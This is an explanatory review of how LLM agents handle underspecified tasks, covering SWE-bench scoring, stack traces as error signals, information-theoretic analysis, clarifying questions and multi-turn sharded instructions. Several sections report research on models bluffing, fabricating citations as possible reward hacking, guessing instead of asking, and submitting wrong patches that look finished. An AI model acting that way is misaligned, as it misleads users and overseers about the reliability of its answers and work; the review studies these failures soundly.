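# LLM agents on underspecified tasks: why they go off track, and what stack traces and other error signals do to help

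## What an agent does with a task, and what an error message tells it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and on its own it can only produce text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses again. Agents now do a good deal of software work, but their users often leave out details they take for granted or describe only a symptom. By default the agent does not stop to ask for the missing information, which *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found for every model it tested. It fills the gap with an assumption and carries on, and if the assumption is wrong, later steps may build on it.

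Software also produces information, such as error messages and test results, that might keep an agent closer to the real problem. Most of the controlled evidence on this comes from program repair, because tests can check whether a repair worked.

### The agent loop

The usual form of the loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At each step the model chooses its next action based on its context, the record of all its observations and actions so far (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on). *ReAct* added a kind of action, called a "thought", that consists only of words. A thought is added to the context but has no effect outside the model and brings back no observation. A guess that the model writes down as a thought therefore sits in the context beside the real observations, and the loop does not require the model to check the guess before acting on it.

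Yao and colleagues also read 50 failed runs by hand for each of two methods on a question-answering test. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model could only reason, and for none when it could also look things up in Wikipedia. With Wikipedia access, 47% of the failures were reasoning errors, which included repeating the same steps, and another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. The model, PaLM-540B, has long been surpassed, so the percentages are out of date, but they are early evidence that an observation helps only if it contains useful information.

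A software repair agent can work with only a command line, as mini-swe-agent does in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues, 2026). The model receives a bug report and a copy of the code. It writes out its reasoning about the next step, then one or more commands, which an isolated environment runs before returning the output. In a typical run, the agent might search the code for a word from the report, open a file, change some lines, run a script to see what happens, and submit the change as a patch. Across 8,649 runs with three models, the agent took an average of 36.6 steps, with a limit of 75. Of the 3,068 runs that failed, 820 hit that limit and 2,075, about two thirds, ended with the agent submitting an incorrect patch, so they looked finished from the outside.

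### How repair is scored

Many of the experiments use the format of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which built its tasks from GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code. Each task starts from an issue, a user's bug report or request, that the project's developers later resolved. The agent receives the issue's text and the repository, the project's whole code, as it stood before the developers' fix. The average issue is 195 words long. The average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests, and the developers' fix touched about 33 lines in one or two files, so a large part of the job is finding the right place to change.

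Hidden tests then determine the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in, so they check that the bug is gone. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch has broken nothing else. The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which the agent's patch passes every test in both sets. A sound repair counts as a failure if the tests are too narrow to accept it.

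In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested resolved 1.96% of the tasks, without an agent loop. The field now mostly uses SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers have screened. The maintainers of SWE-bench compare models on it with mini-swe-agent, which they describe as "just a simple ReAct agent loop". With the same loop, Claude Opus 5 had a score of 97.0% on 1 September 2026, according to Vals AI's leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Vals AI has since closed the leaderboard to new models because scores had saturated.

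That score is hard to trust. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found that 59.4% of them (about 82) had flaws in the tests or the description that made the task extremely difficult or impossible. A score of 97% leaves only 15 tasks unsolved, so the top model must be passing dozens of the flawed ones. Memorization is a likely reason, since every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but has since found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

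Absolute scores matter little here. The informative experiments run the same agent on the same tasks under two conditions that differ in one respect, and compare the resolve rates. Flawed tests and remembered fixes affect both conditions, so much of their influence cancels out, though probably not all of it. A model that remembers the fix needs the report less, which would make missing information look less harmful than it is. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspected this of the coding model Qwen 3 Coder, whose correct assumptions about details they had removed may have inflated its results.

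### Underspecified, hard and ambiguous tasks

A task is underspecified when its description lacks information that even an expert would need to get it right. Vijayvargiya and colleagues take this definition from the rubric behind SWE-bench Verified. In OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, reviewers had to imagine an experienced engineer who has full access to the code but cannot ask questions. They then graded the issue from 0, where it is clear what a solution requires, to 3, where the request is almost impossible to understand without further information.

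Reviewers rated difficulty separately on the same form by estimating how long the work would take, from under 15 minutes to more than four hours. If an issue was too vague to solve, they were to assume that someone had clarified it first. A task can therefore be hard but well specified, such as rewriting half a module to a clear plan, or quick but underspecified, such as changing a fee to "the new amount" when nobody has written that amount down. A stronger model may manage the rewrite, but it still couldn't determine the new fee.

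A short report can still be well specified. OpenAI's example of a good issue, about the function `kernS` in the mathematics library SymPy, is just a few lines of code and the error message they produce. Its reviewer graded it 0. In a longer report to the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user complained that a setting named `copy` had no effect. The report left unclear whether that was intended, and the hidden test required a warning in an exact wording that nobody could have derived from the report. Of the 1,699 issues they read, reviewers flagged 38.3% as underspecified, but that figure is biased upward because one severe grade from any of three reviewers was enough to flag an issue.

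*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification most clearly. It treats a problem as a set of variables, constraints that link them, some known values, and a target to solve for. If Janet had some eggs and ate one, the number she has now is y = x₀ − x₁, where x₁ = 1 but x₀, the number she started with, is unknown. This problem is underspecified because it has only one reading, but y can't be computed without x₀. An ambiguous problem has several readings, each of which can be solved. For example, "Sort the orders by date" is ambiguous if every order has both a purchase date and a delivery date, and an agent that picks the wrong one will still produce a list that looks sorted.

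Papers define underspecification differently. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts both missing and ambiguous information but tests them separately. Across 20,160 runs, missing information lowered success more. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the agents' results to judge whether a gap matters. For code repair, they started with tasks that each of their reference models had solved at least once in three attempts, so that difficulty alone could not easily explain a later failure. They then removed part of the description and ran agents again. A gap is "outcome-critical" if every run fails, "divergent" if some runs succeed and the outcomes vary, and "benign" if the agents reliably infer what is missing. Benign gaps are likely in code repair because the repository contains much of what a bug report leaves out.

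### One bug, reported three ways

Take an invented case. The staff of a web shop can download their orders as a CSV file, a plain-text table that any spreadsheet program opens. One of them writes:

> Export gives an error.

This is a symptom-only report, from which an agent can learn little more than that something about exporting fails visibly. The shop may have several exports, and the cause could be a full disk, a folder the program doesn't have permission to write to, a character the file can't store, a missing value or many other things. An agent might search the code for "export", find a function that writes files without handling errors, and wrap it in a handler that suppresses them. The user would then see no error, but the export would still not produce a file.

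Now the reporter adds what should have happened:

> Export gives an error. I expected a CSV file with one row for every order, and an empty cell wherever a detail is missing.

The exports of customers and products drop out. So do several bad repairs: suppressing the error and delivering nothing, leaving out the troublesome orders, filling the gaps with "unknown". The added sentence settles what counts as success, but it gives little help with the place in the code. (Reports can hold more than this, such as steps to reproduce the bug or a suggested fix; Bruno and colleagues compiled nine types of information from earlier studies of issue reports.)

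Suppose the reporter instead pastes in the stack trace, the list of function calls that were active when the program crashed:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "shop/views.py", line 88, in download_orders
    return write_csv(orders)
  File "shop/export.py", line 41, in write_csv
    writer.writerow(format_row(order))
  File "shop/export.py", line 27, in format_row
    return [order.id, order.shipped_on.strftime("%Y-%m-%d")]
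AttributeError: 'NoneType' object has no attribute 'strftime'
```

Python lists the calls from oldest to newest. The entry for `views.py` shows that the request had reached `download_orders`, which had called `write_csv`, so the problem isn't a dead button, a wrong web address or a different export. At line 41 of `export.py`, the program was preparing a row from an order. At line 27, it was turning that order into two cells, the order's number and its shipping date. `strftime` is the Python function that writes a date as text.

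The last line gives the type of error and a message. `None` is Python's value for "nothing here", and it has no `strftime` method. Line 27 uses `strftime` only once, on `order.shipped_on`, so that value was `None`. The order existed, because Python evaluates `order.id` first and did so without an error. This rules out the disk, the folder and the odd character as causes. Some order has no shipping date, and `format_row` was written as if every order had one.

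The trace still doesn't show which fix is wanted or where the fault began. A blank cell, a skipped order and the word "unknown" would each stop the crash, and only the reporter's sentence about expected behaviour shows which is right. The order may in fact have shipped, and an earlier routine may have lost the date. Line 27 would then be only where the fault became visible, and a blank cell would hide its cause. *KernelDiag* (2026), a system for diagnosing crashes in operating-system kernels, is designed to address this second problem. Its agent reasons backwards to the earliest point at which something went wrong, and it separates the files that probably contain the fault from those that only pass it on or expose it.

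Real bugs divide in similar ways. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Various Software Artifacts for Better LLM-based Bug Localization and Program Repair*, describe three from a Java library:

- A text-replacement function crashed on a missing value, much like the export. The trace named the line, and with it GPT-4o-mini added the missing check.
- A search that should ignore capitals treated "ß" as a match for "SS". The trace only repeated the test case, and GPT-4o produced a correct patch once it had the developers' discussion of the expected behaviour.
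- A function that reads numbers from text took `0x80000000` for an ordinary integer, although it is too large for one. The trace ended at line 474, while the faulty condition stood at line 471, and neither the trace nor the issue text led to a nearly correct patch. The value of one variable during the run brought the model closer, though still not to a correct fix.

Feng and colleagues picked these cases to motivate their method, so they illustrate the differences without showing how common each kind of bug is.

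### Four kinds of signal

A stack trace is one kind of grounding signal, meaning information from the system being worked on, rather than from the model, that helps show whether something the agent believes is true. These signals differ in what has to go wrong before they appear and in how close to the fault they point.

In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) note that a crash breaks a rule of the programming language, so the interpreter (the program that runs the code) can detect it without any information about what the programmer wanted. They also list three conditions for a fault to become visible: the faulty line has to run, it has to corrupt the program's state, and the corrupted state has to reach the output. A crash usually happens when the state is corrupted, which tends to be close to the fault.

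A compiler message comes even earlier. A compiler translates source code into a form the machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the language's rules, for instance by using a name that does not exist or a number where text belongs. Some strict languages also reject code that uses a possibly missing value without first checking for it. In one of those languages, if the date field had been marked as optional, the export function would not have compiled, and the message would have pointed to the equivalent of line 27 before any order triggered the bug. The compiler's checks cover every possible run, but they catch only certain kinds of mistakes, and they can't determine whether an unshipped order belongs in the file.

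An assertion failure is a failed test in which the program ran to the end and returned a wrong result. Suppose a careless repair skips every order without a date. A test that exports three orders, one of them unshipped, then fails with a message such as "expected 3 rows, got 2". The code breaks no rule of the language, and only the number written into the test exposes the error. The trace gives the line of the test that made the comparison, and, as Adnan and Kuhn point out, that line is the same wherever the fault is. They express the difference in bits of information. The agent learns that a row is missing but has to work out which code dropped it.

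A silent fault produces wrong results without raising an error or failing a test. Adnan and Kuhn give the example of a function that tests for odd numbers when the task asked for even ones. The function runs without an error, and only a test with the right expected value would catch the mistake. The export could similarly write each date one day early, with every row present and every cell filled. An agent that takes a run without errors as proof of success would have no reason to check further.

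## How far an error signal can narrow the search

The closer an error signal points to the fault, the less code the agent has to search. Adnan and Kuhn quantify this using information theory, which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty. A vague task also leaves open what the user wants, and the agent may guess instead of asking. Separate theories deal with those two problems.

### Measuring a clue in bits

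Suppose that exactly one line of a program is faulty, at location L. The entropy H(L) measures, in bits, how uncertain the agent is about that location. If n lines are equally likely to be faulty, the entropy is log₂ n bits, so each doubling of the number of lines adds one bit. That gives 5 bits for 32 lines and almost 19 for the 438,000 lines of an average SWE-bench repository. An agent usually starts with lower entropy than this, because a bug report that mentions exporting, for example, makes some lines far more likely than others.

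The mutual information between L and an observation o is the number of bits by which o reduces this uncertainty on average:

I(L;o) = H(L) − H(L|o)

Here H(L|o) is the uncertainty that remains after the agent sees o. If o would look the same wherever the fault was, the mutual information is zero.

After a failed test, an agent might see the execution trace τ, which records every state the program passed through. It might see only the output y, which is the last of those states, or only the verdict b, which is pass or fail. Anyone who has τ can read off y, and anyone who has y and the expected value can work out b. Each step throws detail away and none can add any, so

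I(L;b) ≤ I(L;y) ≤ I(L;τ)

The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, says that processing an observation cannot add information about its source. A verdict has two possible values, so it provides at most one bit. An output never provides more information than the trace it comes from, and it often provides less, because many different runs end in the same value. If the shop's export has two rows instead of three, a filter may have dropped an order, a loop may have stopped early, or a database query may have missed one. The values of the variables at each step would distinguish these cases.

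A stack trace is a small extract from the full execution trace, so it can't provide more information about the fault's location, L, than the full trace does. It is still valuable because crashes tend to happen close to the fault, so a different faulty line would typically produce a different stack trace. When an assertion fails, the reported line number is the same whichever line is faulty, so it has no mutual information with L. The agent can then learn about the location only from the expected and actual values.

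### A worked example

In a hypothetical program with 1,024 functions, exactly one is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. The uncertainty is therefore log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The program crashes and leaves a stack trace of eight frames, each in a different function. If the faulty function is certainly among these eight, and each is equally likely, log₂ 8 = 3 bits remain. The stack trace has provided 7 bits, and the agent can read the eight functions in a few steps.

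Now suppose that the stack trace contains the faulty function only 80% of the time. This can happen because a routine that corrupts some data and then finishes is no longer active when the crash comes, like the routine that might have lost the shipping date. The agent is now uncertain about whether the fault is in the stack trace at all, about which of the eight functions it is in if so, and about which of the other 1,016 if not:

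h₂(0.8) + 0.8 × log₂ 8 + 0.2 × log₂ 1,016 ≈ 0.72 + 2.40 + 2.00 ≈ 5.1 bits

The first term, h₂(0.8), is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" 80% of the time. The stack trace now provides about 4.9 bits instead of 7. This leaves the agent as uncertain as if it had 35 equally likely functions to check instead of eight. If it treats the stack trace as infallible, it will search the wrong eight functions one time in five.

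Without such a clue, the agent can still try repairs one at a time and see whether the tests pass. Adnan and Kuhn calculate how much information each attempt gives when there are 1,000 equally likely repairs, or about 10 bits of uncertainty. The first attempt yields about 0.011 bits on average. It has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, which would remove all the uncertainty. Otherwise it rules out one candidate and reduces the uncertainty by about 0.0014 bits.

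Testing candidates one at a time narrows the search slowly. A test that split the candidates in half would provide a full bit of information, and ten such tests would be enough to single out one repair in 1,000. Programmers search in a similar way for the change that introduced a bug. They test the version in the middle of the project's history, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. An agent that edits one suspicious line after another depends on good guesses, which is why Adnan and Kuhn conclude that most of its guidance must come from the model's prior knowledge, the structure of the edits, or feedback more detailed than a pass/fail verdict.

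Not every bug has a single faulty line, since many fixes change several lines and a missing feature has no faulty line. Some candidate lines are also more likely to be faulty than others. For both reasons, the calculation is more useful for comparing signals than for predicting how many steps an agent will need.

### What a model can use

Mutual information is an upper limit, and a real model may get much less out of a trace. An ideal reasoner with the code and the failing input could work out every state of the run, so an execution trace would give it nothing new. The trace still helps a real model, because working out a run without executing the code is unreliable. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.98, it gets all 50 steps of a run right with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Better models can follow longer runs, but long runs remain a problem. At 99.9% per step, a model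 would get through 50 steps 95% of the time, but through 500 steps only 61% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the model never notices one and recovers, and that it can't run anything. It also comes from Adnan and Kuhn, except for the 99.9% case. An agent with a command line can print the values instead, if it can reproduce the failure. In the web shop it may not be able to, because the order that caused the crash is in a database the agent can't see. A stack trace from the shop's server would then give even an ideal reasoner new information.

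Usable information is what a particular observer can extract with limited computing power. Adding data never reduces mutual information, but it can reduce usable information, for instance when a long trace distracts the model from the one line that matters. Adnan and Kuhn therefore predicted that one trace would help at least as much as several, and their repair experiment supported this. They also expected traces to help with slips, such as a wrong condition, but not with a misread task. When an agent misreads the task, the trace accurately records what the program did but doesn't show that it should have done something else.

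The usable information in a trace depends on the model as well as the trace, so nobody can calculate it from the trace alone. Measuring how much a given model gains from a given signal requires experiments.

### A vague task as a set of solutions

An agent that knows exactly why the export crashes still has to choose whether to leave the cell blank, skip the order or write "unknown". *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) defines this kind of ambiguity with two sets. S is the set of all solutions that meet the stated requirements, and A is the set of solutions that the user would accept. The task is ambiguous if A is only part of S. This definition covers both missing information and descriptions that can be read in several ways.

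Ambiguity in this sense is a property of the task and doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A model may give ten different answers to a hard problem that is clearly described, or misread a vague request the same way ten times. Disagreement among its answers is therefore an unreliable sign that it should ask for clarification.

One remedy is to train models on people's preferences, so that they fill gaps the way most users would want. This works for typical users and fails for the accountant who, unlike most, wants unshipped orders left out. The other remedy is to ask. A question divides S into groups, one for each possible answer, and the answer eliminates every group but one. If all solutions in S are equally likely and the user answers truthfully, the uncertainty that remains is on average

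Σ (|Sₐ| / |S|) × log₂ |Sₐ|

where Sₐ is the group of solutions that fits answer a, |Sₐ| is its size, and the sum runs over all possible answers. For a fixed number of answers, the result is smallest when the groups are equal in size.

Say there are 16 equally likely repairs of the export, so identifying the right one takes 4 bits of information. If eight of them include unshipped orders, asking whether those orders belong in the file yields one bit. If only one repair writes "n/a" in the empty cell, asking whether to write it yields about 0.34 bits on average. The agent could instead list all 16 and ask the user to pick, which would yield all 4 bits but require the user to study 16 programs. Kobalczyk and colleagues prefer questions that have few possible answers and split the solutions evenly. In their method, the model writes several candidate solutions and questions, then asks the question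 that best divides the solutions.

The assumptions are strong. Real users give wrong answers or say that they don't know, but Kobalczyk and colleagues treat such answers as noise and leave them out of their model. They assume equal likelihood because the user's true preferences are unknown. The LLM also writes the candidate solutions itself, so an interpretation that none of them reflects can't influence which question it asks.

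*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same measure, but nobody can compute it exactly for open-ended goals and replies. The paper instead trains a model to ask questions by rewarding it for how much the exchange raises the probability the model assigns to the text of the user's true goal. If the model asks nothing, the reward is zero. The method requires training tasks with known goals and a simulated user that reveals a detail only when the question is specific. If the simulated user revealed details more freely, the model could earn the reward by asking generic questions.

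Asking also helps only if the agent identifies which requirement is still open. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports a test on τ²-bench, where agents handle customer requests with tools. When the experimenters hid an identifier that the user had stated, the trained agent already asked for it in 76% of cases, and 94% of those gaps closed. This accounted for only about one point of a 12.7-point loss. The paper concludes that the agent can ask questions but doesn't identify which requirement is open.

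Error signals such as stack traces mostly help an agent rule out causes of a failure, while answers from users mostly help it rule out results they wouldn't accept. The agent can sometimes infer the user's answer from the existing code. For example, if the invoice export already leaves missing dates blank, the agent has a reasonable basis for doing the same with orders.

### Why a model may guess instead of asking

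Agents may seldom ask for clarification because of how developers grade models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most popular benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know" or a request for clarification. Abstaining therefore always scores 0, while a guess scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right.

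Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers the grader accepts. This is because the set of possible answers is finite and the grader accepts at least one of them, so at least one answer must have some chance of being right.

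SWE-bench gives a score of 0 to both an incorrect patch and a reply that the report is too vague. If an agent receives the report "Export gives an error" and has a 5% chance of finding the right repair, it maximises its expected score by submitting a patch, although a real user would probably prefer a question to a patch that is wrong 95% of the time.

If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, 3 above 75%, and 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it.

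Results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how grading by accuracy can favour a model that makes more errors. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

In a second experiment, Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule to four stronger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stakes rose, but with scoring equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four still scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. Their training may have made guessing a habit, or they may misjudge how likely they are to be right, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

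The 2025 paper's definition of an error explicitly excludes cases that depend on hidden context, such as when a user asks about phones but means landlines. This exclusion affects its theory of how errors arise in the first phase of training, when a model learns to predict text. Its argument about grading still applies to vague tasks, because it allows for any uncertainty about which answer the grader will accept, including uncertainty about what the user meant.

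### Does the reward cause the guessing?

The arithmetic shows what a score-maximising test-taker would do, but not that grading made today's models guess. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the joint work with Kalai and colleagues "entirely theoretical", and the later SimpleQA experiments did not train any models.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models at successive stages of training on 900 questions. The share of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant, to 56.7% after it. This fits the incentive account, since a made-up reference looks as good as a real one to a grader who doesn't check. But Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be largest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it wasn't. Models that were just following the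 instruction to supply citations could produce the same numbers. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) changed the reward in *Honesty Is a Race*, though only for small models. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. The verdict "correct" always earns b points, because no test can confirm it. The verdict "buggy" earns r points only if the model also supplies an input on which the function fails. If the model finds such an input with probability p, an honest attempt on a buggy function earns p × r on average, and bluffing by answering "correct" earns b. For one of the code models, p was 0.735 at the start, so with r = 1, bluffing earned more whenever b was above 0.735.

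Training largely followed this comparison. Across seven conditions, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, honest answers never collapsed in runs that started with p × r greater than b. In runs that started below that threshold, they usually collapsed unless the model got better at honest attempts quickly enough to make them worthwhile. But when the reward for the honest verdict was so large that p × r was three times b, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

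These results are good evidence that rewards can teach a model to bluff, but they don't establish how much of the guessing in large commercial agents comes from rewards. Still, the "correct" verdict resembles an agent's report that its patch works when no available test could show otherwise.

A reward can also encourage a model to say what information is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes one for questions that lack necessary information. The model receives 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies what is missing, which a second model judges by comparing the explanation with a reference. It receives nothing if it answers the question. This scheme, like the one from Deng and colleagues, depends on training examples for which somebody already knows what is missing.

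Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that no reward can teach a language model when to abstain, because the model must always produce a continuation and has no internal record of what it knows. They report that false answers disappeared only when an external program checked each claim against a structured body of facts and blocked those that failed.

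The first part of this argument is weak. A model can produce "I don't know" as a continuation like any other, and GPT-5-mini, which declined 63.2% of the questions, made far fewer errors than o4-mini. The experiment with the external checker is compatible with both views, because it shows that a check can stop false answers but not how much a better reward would have achieved without one. The argument for outside checks is stronger where the model has no way of knowing the answer. For example, an error message from a shop's server could give a model the contents of that shop's database, which no training could do.

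Another assumption in the grading argument is that abstaining ends the task. An agent in a loop can ask a question, get an answer and then submit a patch. If the answer raises its chance of passing the hidden tests, right-or-wrong grading rewards asking. In the standard form of SWE-bench, nobody can reply, so an agent gains nothing by asking.

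## Experiments in which instructions arrive incomplete

In some experiments outside bug repair, the missing information arrives later, one message at a time. A model could wait for it or ask, but models often answer straight away. The main evidence comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), which tested models on the same tasks given in one complete message and in pieces.

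### Cutting an instruction into pieces

Laban and Hayashi take their tasks from existing benchmarks that state everything at once. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. They split this into five "shards" with one piece of information each. The first shard always gives the overall goal, which here is to find how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight. The other four cover who he is fighting (his sister), how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants, and how fast they melt. The right answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour. A model that answers before it receives the shard about melting will probably give three hours.

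GPT-4o proposed how to split each instruction into shards. Laban and Hayashi discarded an instruction if listing all its shards together produced less than 80% of the original's score, then checked and edited the rest by hand.

In each conversation, a second model (GPT-4o-mini) plays the user. It has all the shards and reveals at most one per message, choosing one that fits the last reply. If the model under test asks how fast Jay works, it gets his speed. Whenever a reply contains a complete answer, the system scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out, and the best answer counts. Nobody tells the model under test that the first message it receives is incomplete.

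The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, describing tables in a sentence, and summarising about twenty documents. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about 600 instructions. They did ten runs per instruction and condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

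Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, and the average loss was 39% of the score with the full instruction. GPT-4.1 was typical. Its average scores out of 100 were:

| Task | Full instruction | All shards in one message | One shard at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
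| Table descriptions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The middle column, where models get all the shards in one list, is a control for rewording. If the shards had lost information or were harder to read, models would do badly here too. On average they kept 95.1% of their score, so rewording explains about 5 of the 39 points. Rewording mattered more for three of the weakest models, which kept between 86% and 92%.

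A translation task tested whether long conversations alone cause the drop. Each message added two German sentences, and the model had to translate everything so far. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse than when they received the whole document at once. A new sentence in a translation leaves the earlier ones as they were. Laban and Hayashi suspect that the drop occurs only in tasks where new information can change the whole answer, as the detail that snowballs melt does.

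### Aptitude and unreliability

A model's average score can fall because it can no longer solve some tasks, or because it solves them only on some runs. Laban and Hayashi separate these two causes using the ten scores that a model gets on each instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly the model's score on a good run. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between a good run and a bad one. They average each measure over all instructions.

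In their worked example, two models each average 60% on ten pass/fail instructions. The first always solves six of them and never solves the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The second solves each of nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the last, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 90. Users can learn which tasks to avoid with the first model, but they can't tell in advance whether a run of the second will go well.

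With shards, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving good and bad runs of the same instruction about 50 points apart. Stronger models were more reliable than weaker ones on full instructions, but not on shards. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, did little to help with shards. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 on full instructions but stayed around 30 on shards. Laban and Hayashi attribute this to tiny differences in early replies, which can change the rest of the conversation.

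These measures are coarse for pass/fail tasks. A model that solves an instruction in seven of ten runs and one that solves it in three both score 100 for aptitude and 100 for unreliability. The success rate can therefore fall sharply without changing aptitude. The small fall in aptitude shows that the model can usually still find a correct answer, but not that it does so nearly as often.

### Early answers and what they leave behind

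The answer "three hours" rests on the assumption that nothing else affects the number of snowballs. Once a model gives that answer, it stays in the context and can influence every later reply.

Laban and Hayashi looked for this effect by checking when models gave their first complete answer. They could do this only for the Python and maths tasks, because models usually answered the other four tasks in their first reply. The average score was 30.9 when the first answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Models that answered early did worse even though they had more attempts and only the best one counted. This is only a correlation, and the instructions that lead a model to answer early may also be harder for other reasons.

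Answers also got longer as conversations went on. The final attempts were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the full instruction, and even correct Python programs were 27% longer. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models build on their previous attempt without removing the assumptions in it. Longer replies tended to score lower on five of the six tasks. o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reason at length before they reply, but their performance fell about as much as that of the other models. Their replies were a third longer on average, which left more room for assumptions.

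Repeating the instructions at the end provides better evidence that the earlier conversation does harm. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when all the shards came in one message and 59.1 when they arrived over several messages. When the simulated user ended the conversation by restating every shard, it scored 76.6. That last message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation probably caused the remaining difference. For the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) also warned models at the start that the instructions would probably be incomplete and spread over several messages, which raised scores by only 1%.

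Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, directly tested how a model's earlier replies affect its last one. In finished conversations, they replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its last reply again. If a model fails because it relies on its own early answers, this should improve the last reply. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

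That gain is small because large improvements and large losses partly cancel out. On pass/fail tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Tool calls improved by 0.223, while Python functions got worse by 0.133, perhaps because a half-finished function is a useful start. The average gap between full and sharded instructions in the same study was about 0.19, or seven times what the replacement recovered. Relying on earlier answers therefore causes some of the failures, but this test doesn't show that it explains all of them.

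Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with the full instruction. In 64% of them, replacing at least one reply improved the result. The position of the reply made little difference, so an agent couldn't repair its context just by discarding its first guess. Some of these improvements were luck, because rerunning a conversation can change its outcome even without an edit. In a smaller check on Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply still helped more than rerunning the conversation.

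### Has the drop shrunk?

The drop is somewhat smaller in newer models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an update by Laban's team in which the average loss was 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the baseline as all shards sent in a single message, and against that baseline the original loss would have been about 36%.

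Li and colleagues tested newer and older models side by side. The gap between scores with full and sharded instructions was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for GPT-4o, which was also in the original experiment. GPT-5.6 Luna's gap was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's. The three gaps are absolute differences, and the study scored only the final answer, so they aren't comparable with the 39%. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with full instructions but not the smallest gap, so doing well on complete tasks doesn't guarantee doing well on incomplete ones. Stronger models have appeared since, and their gaps may be smaller.

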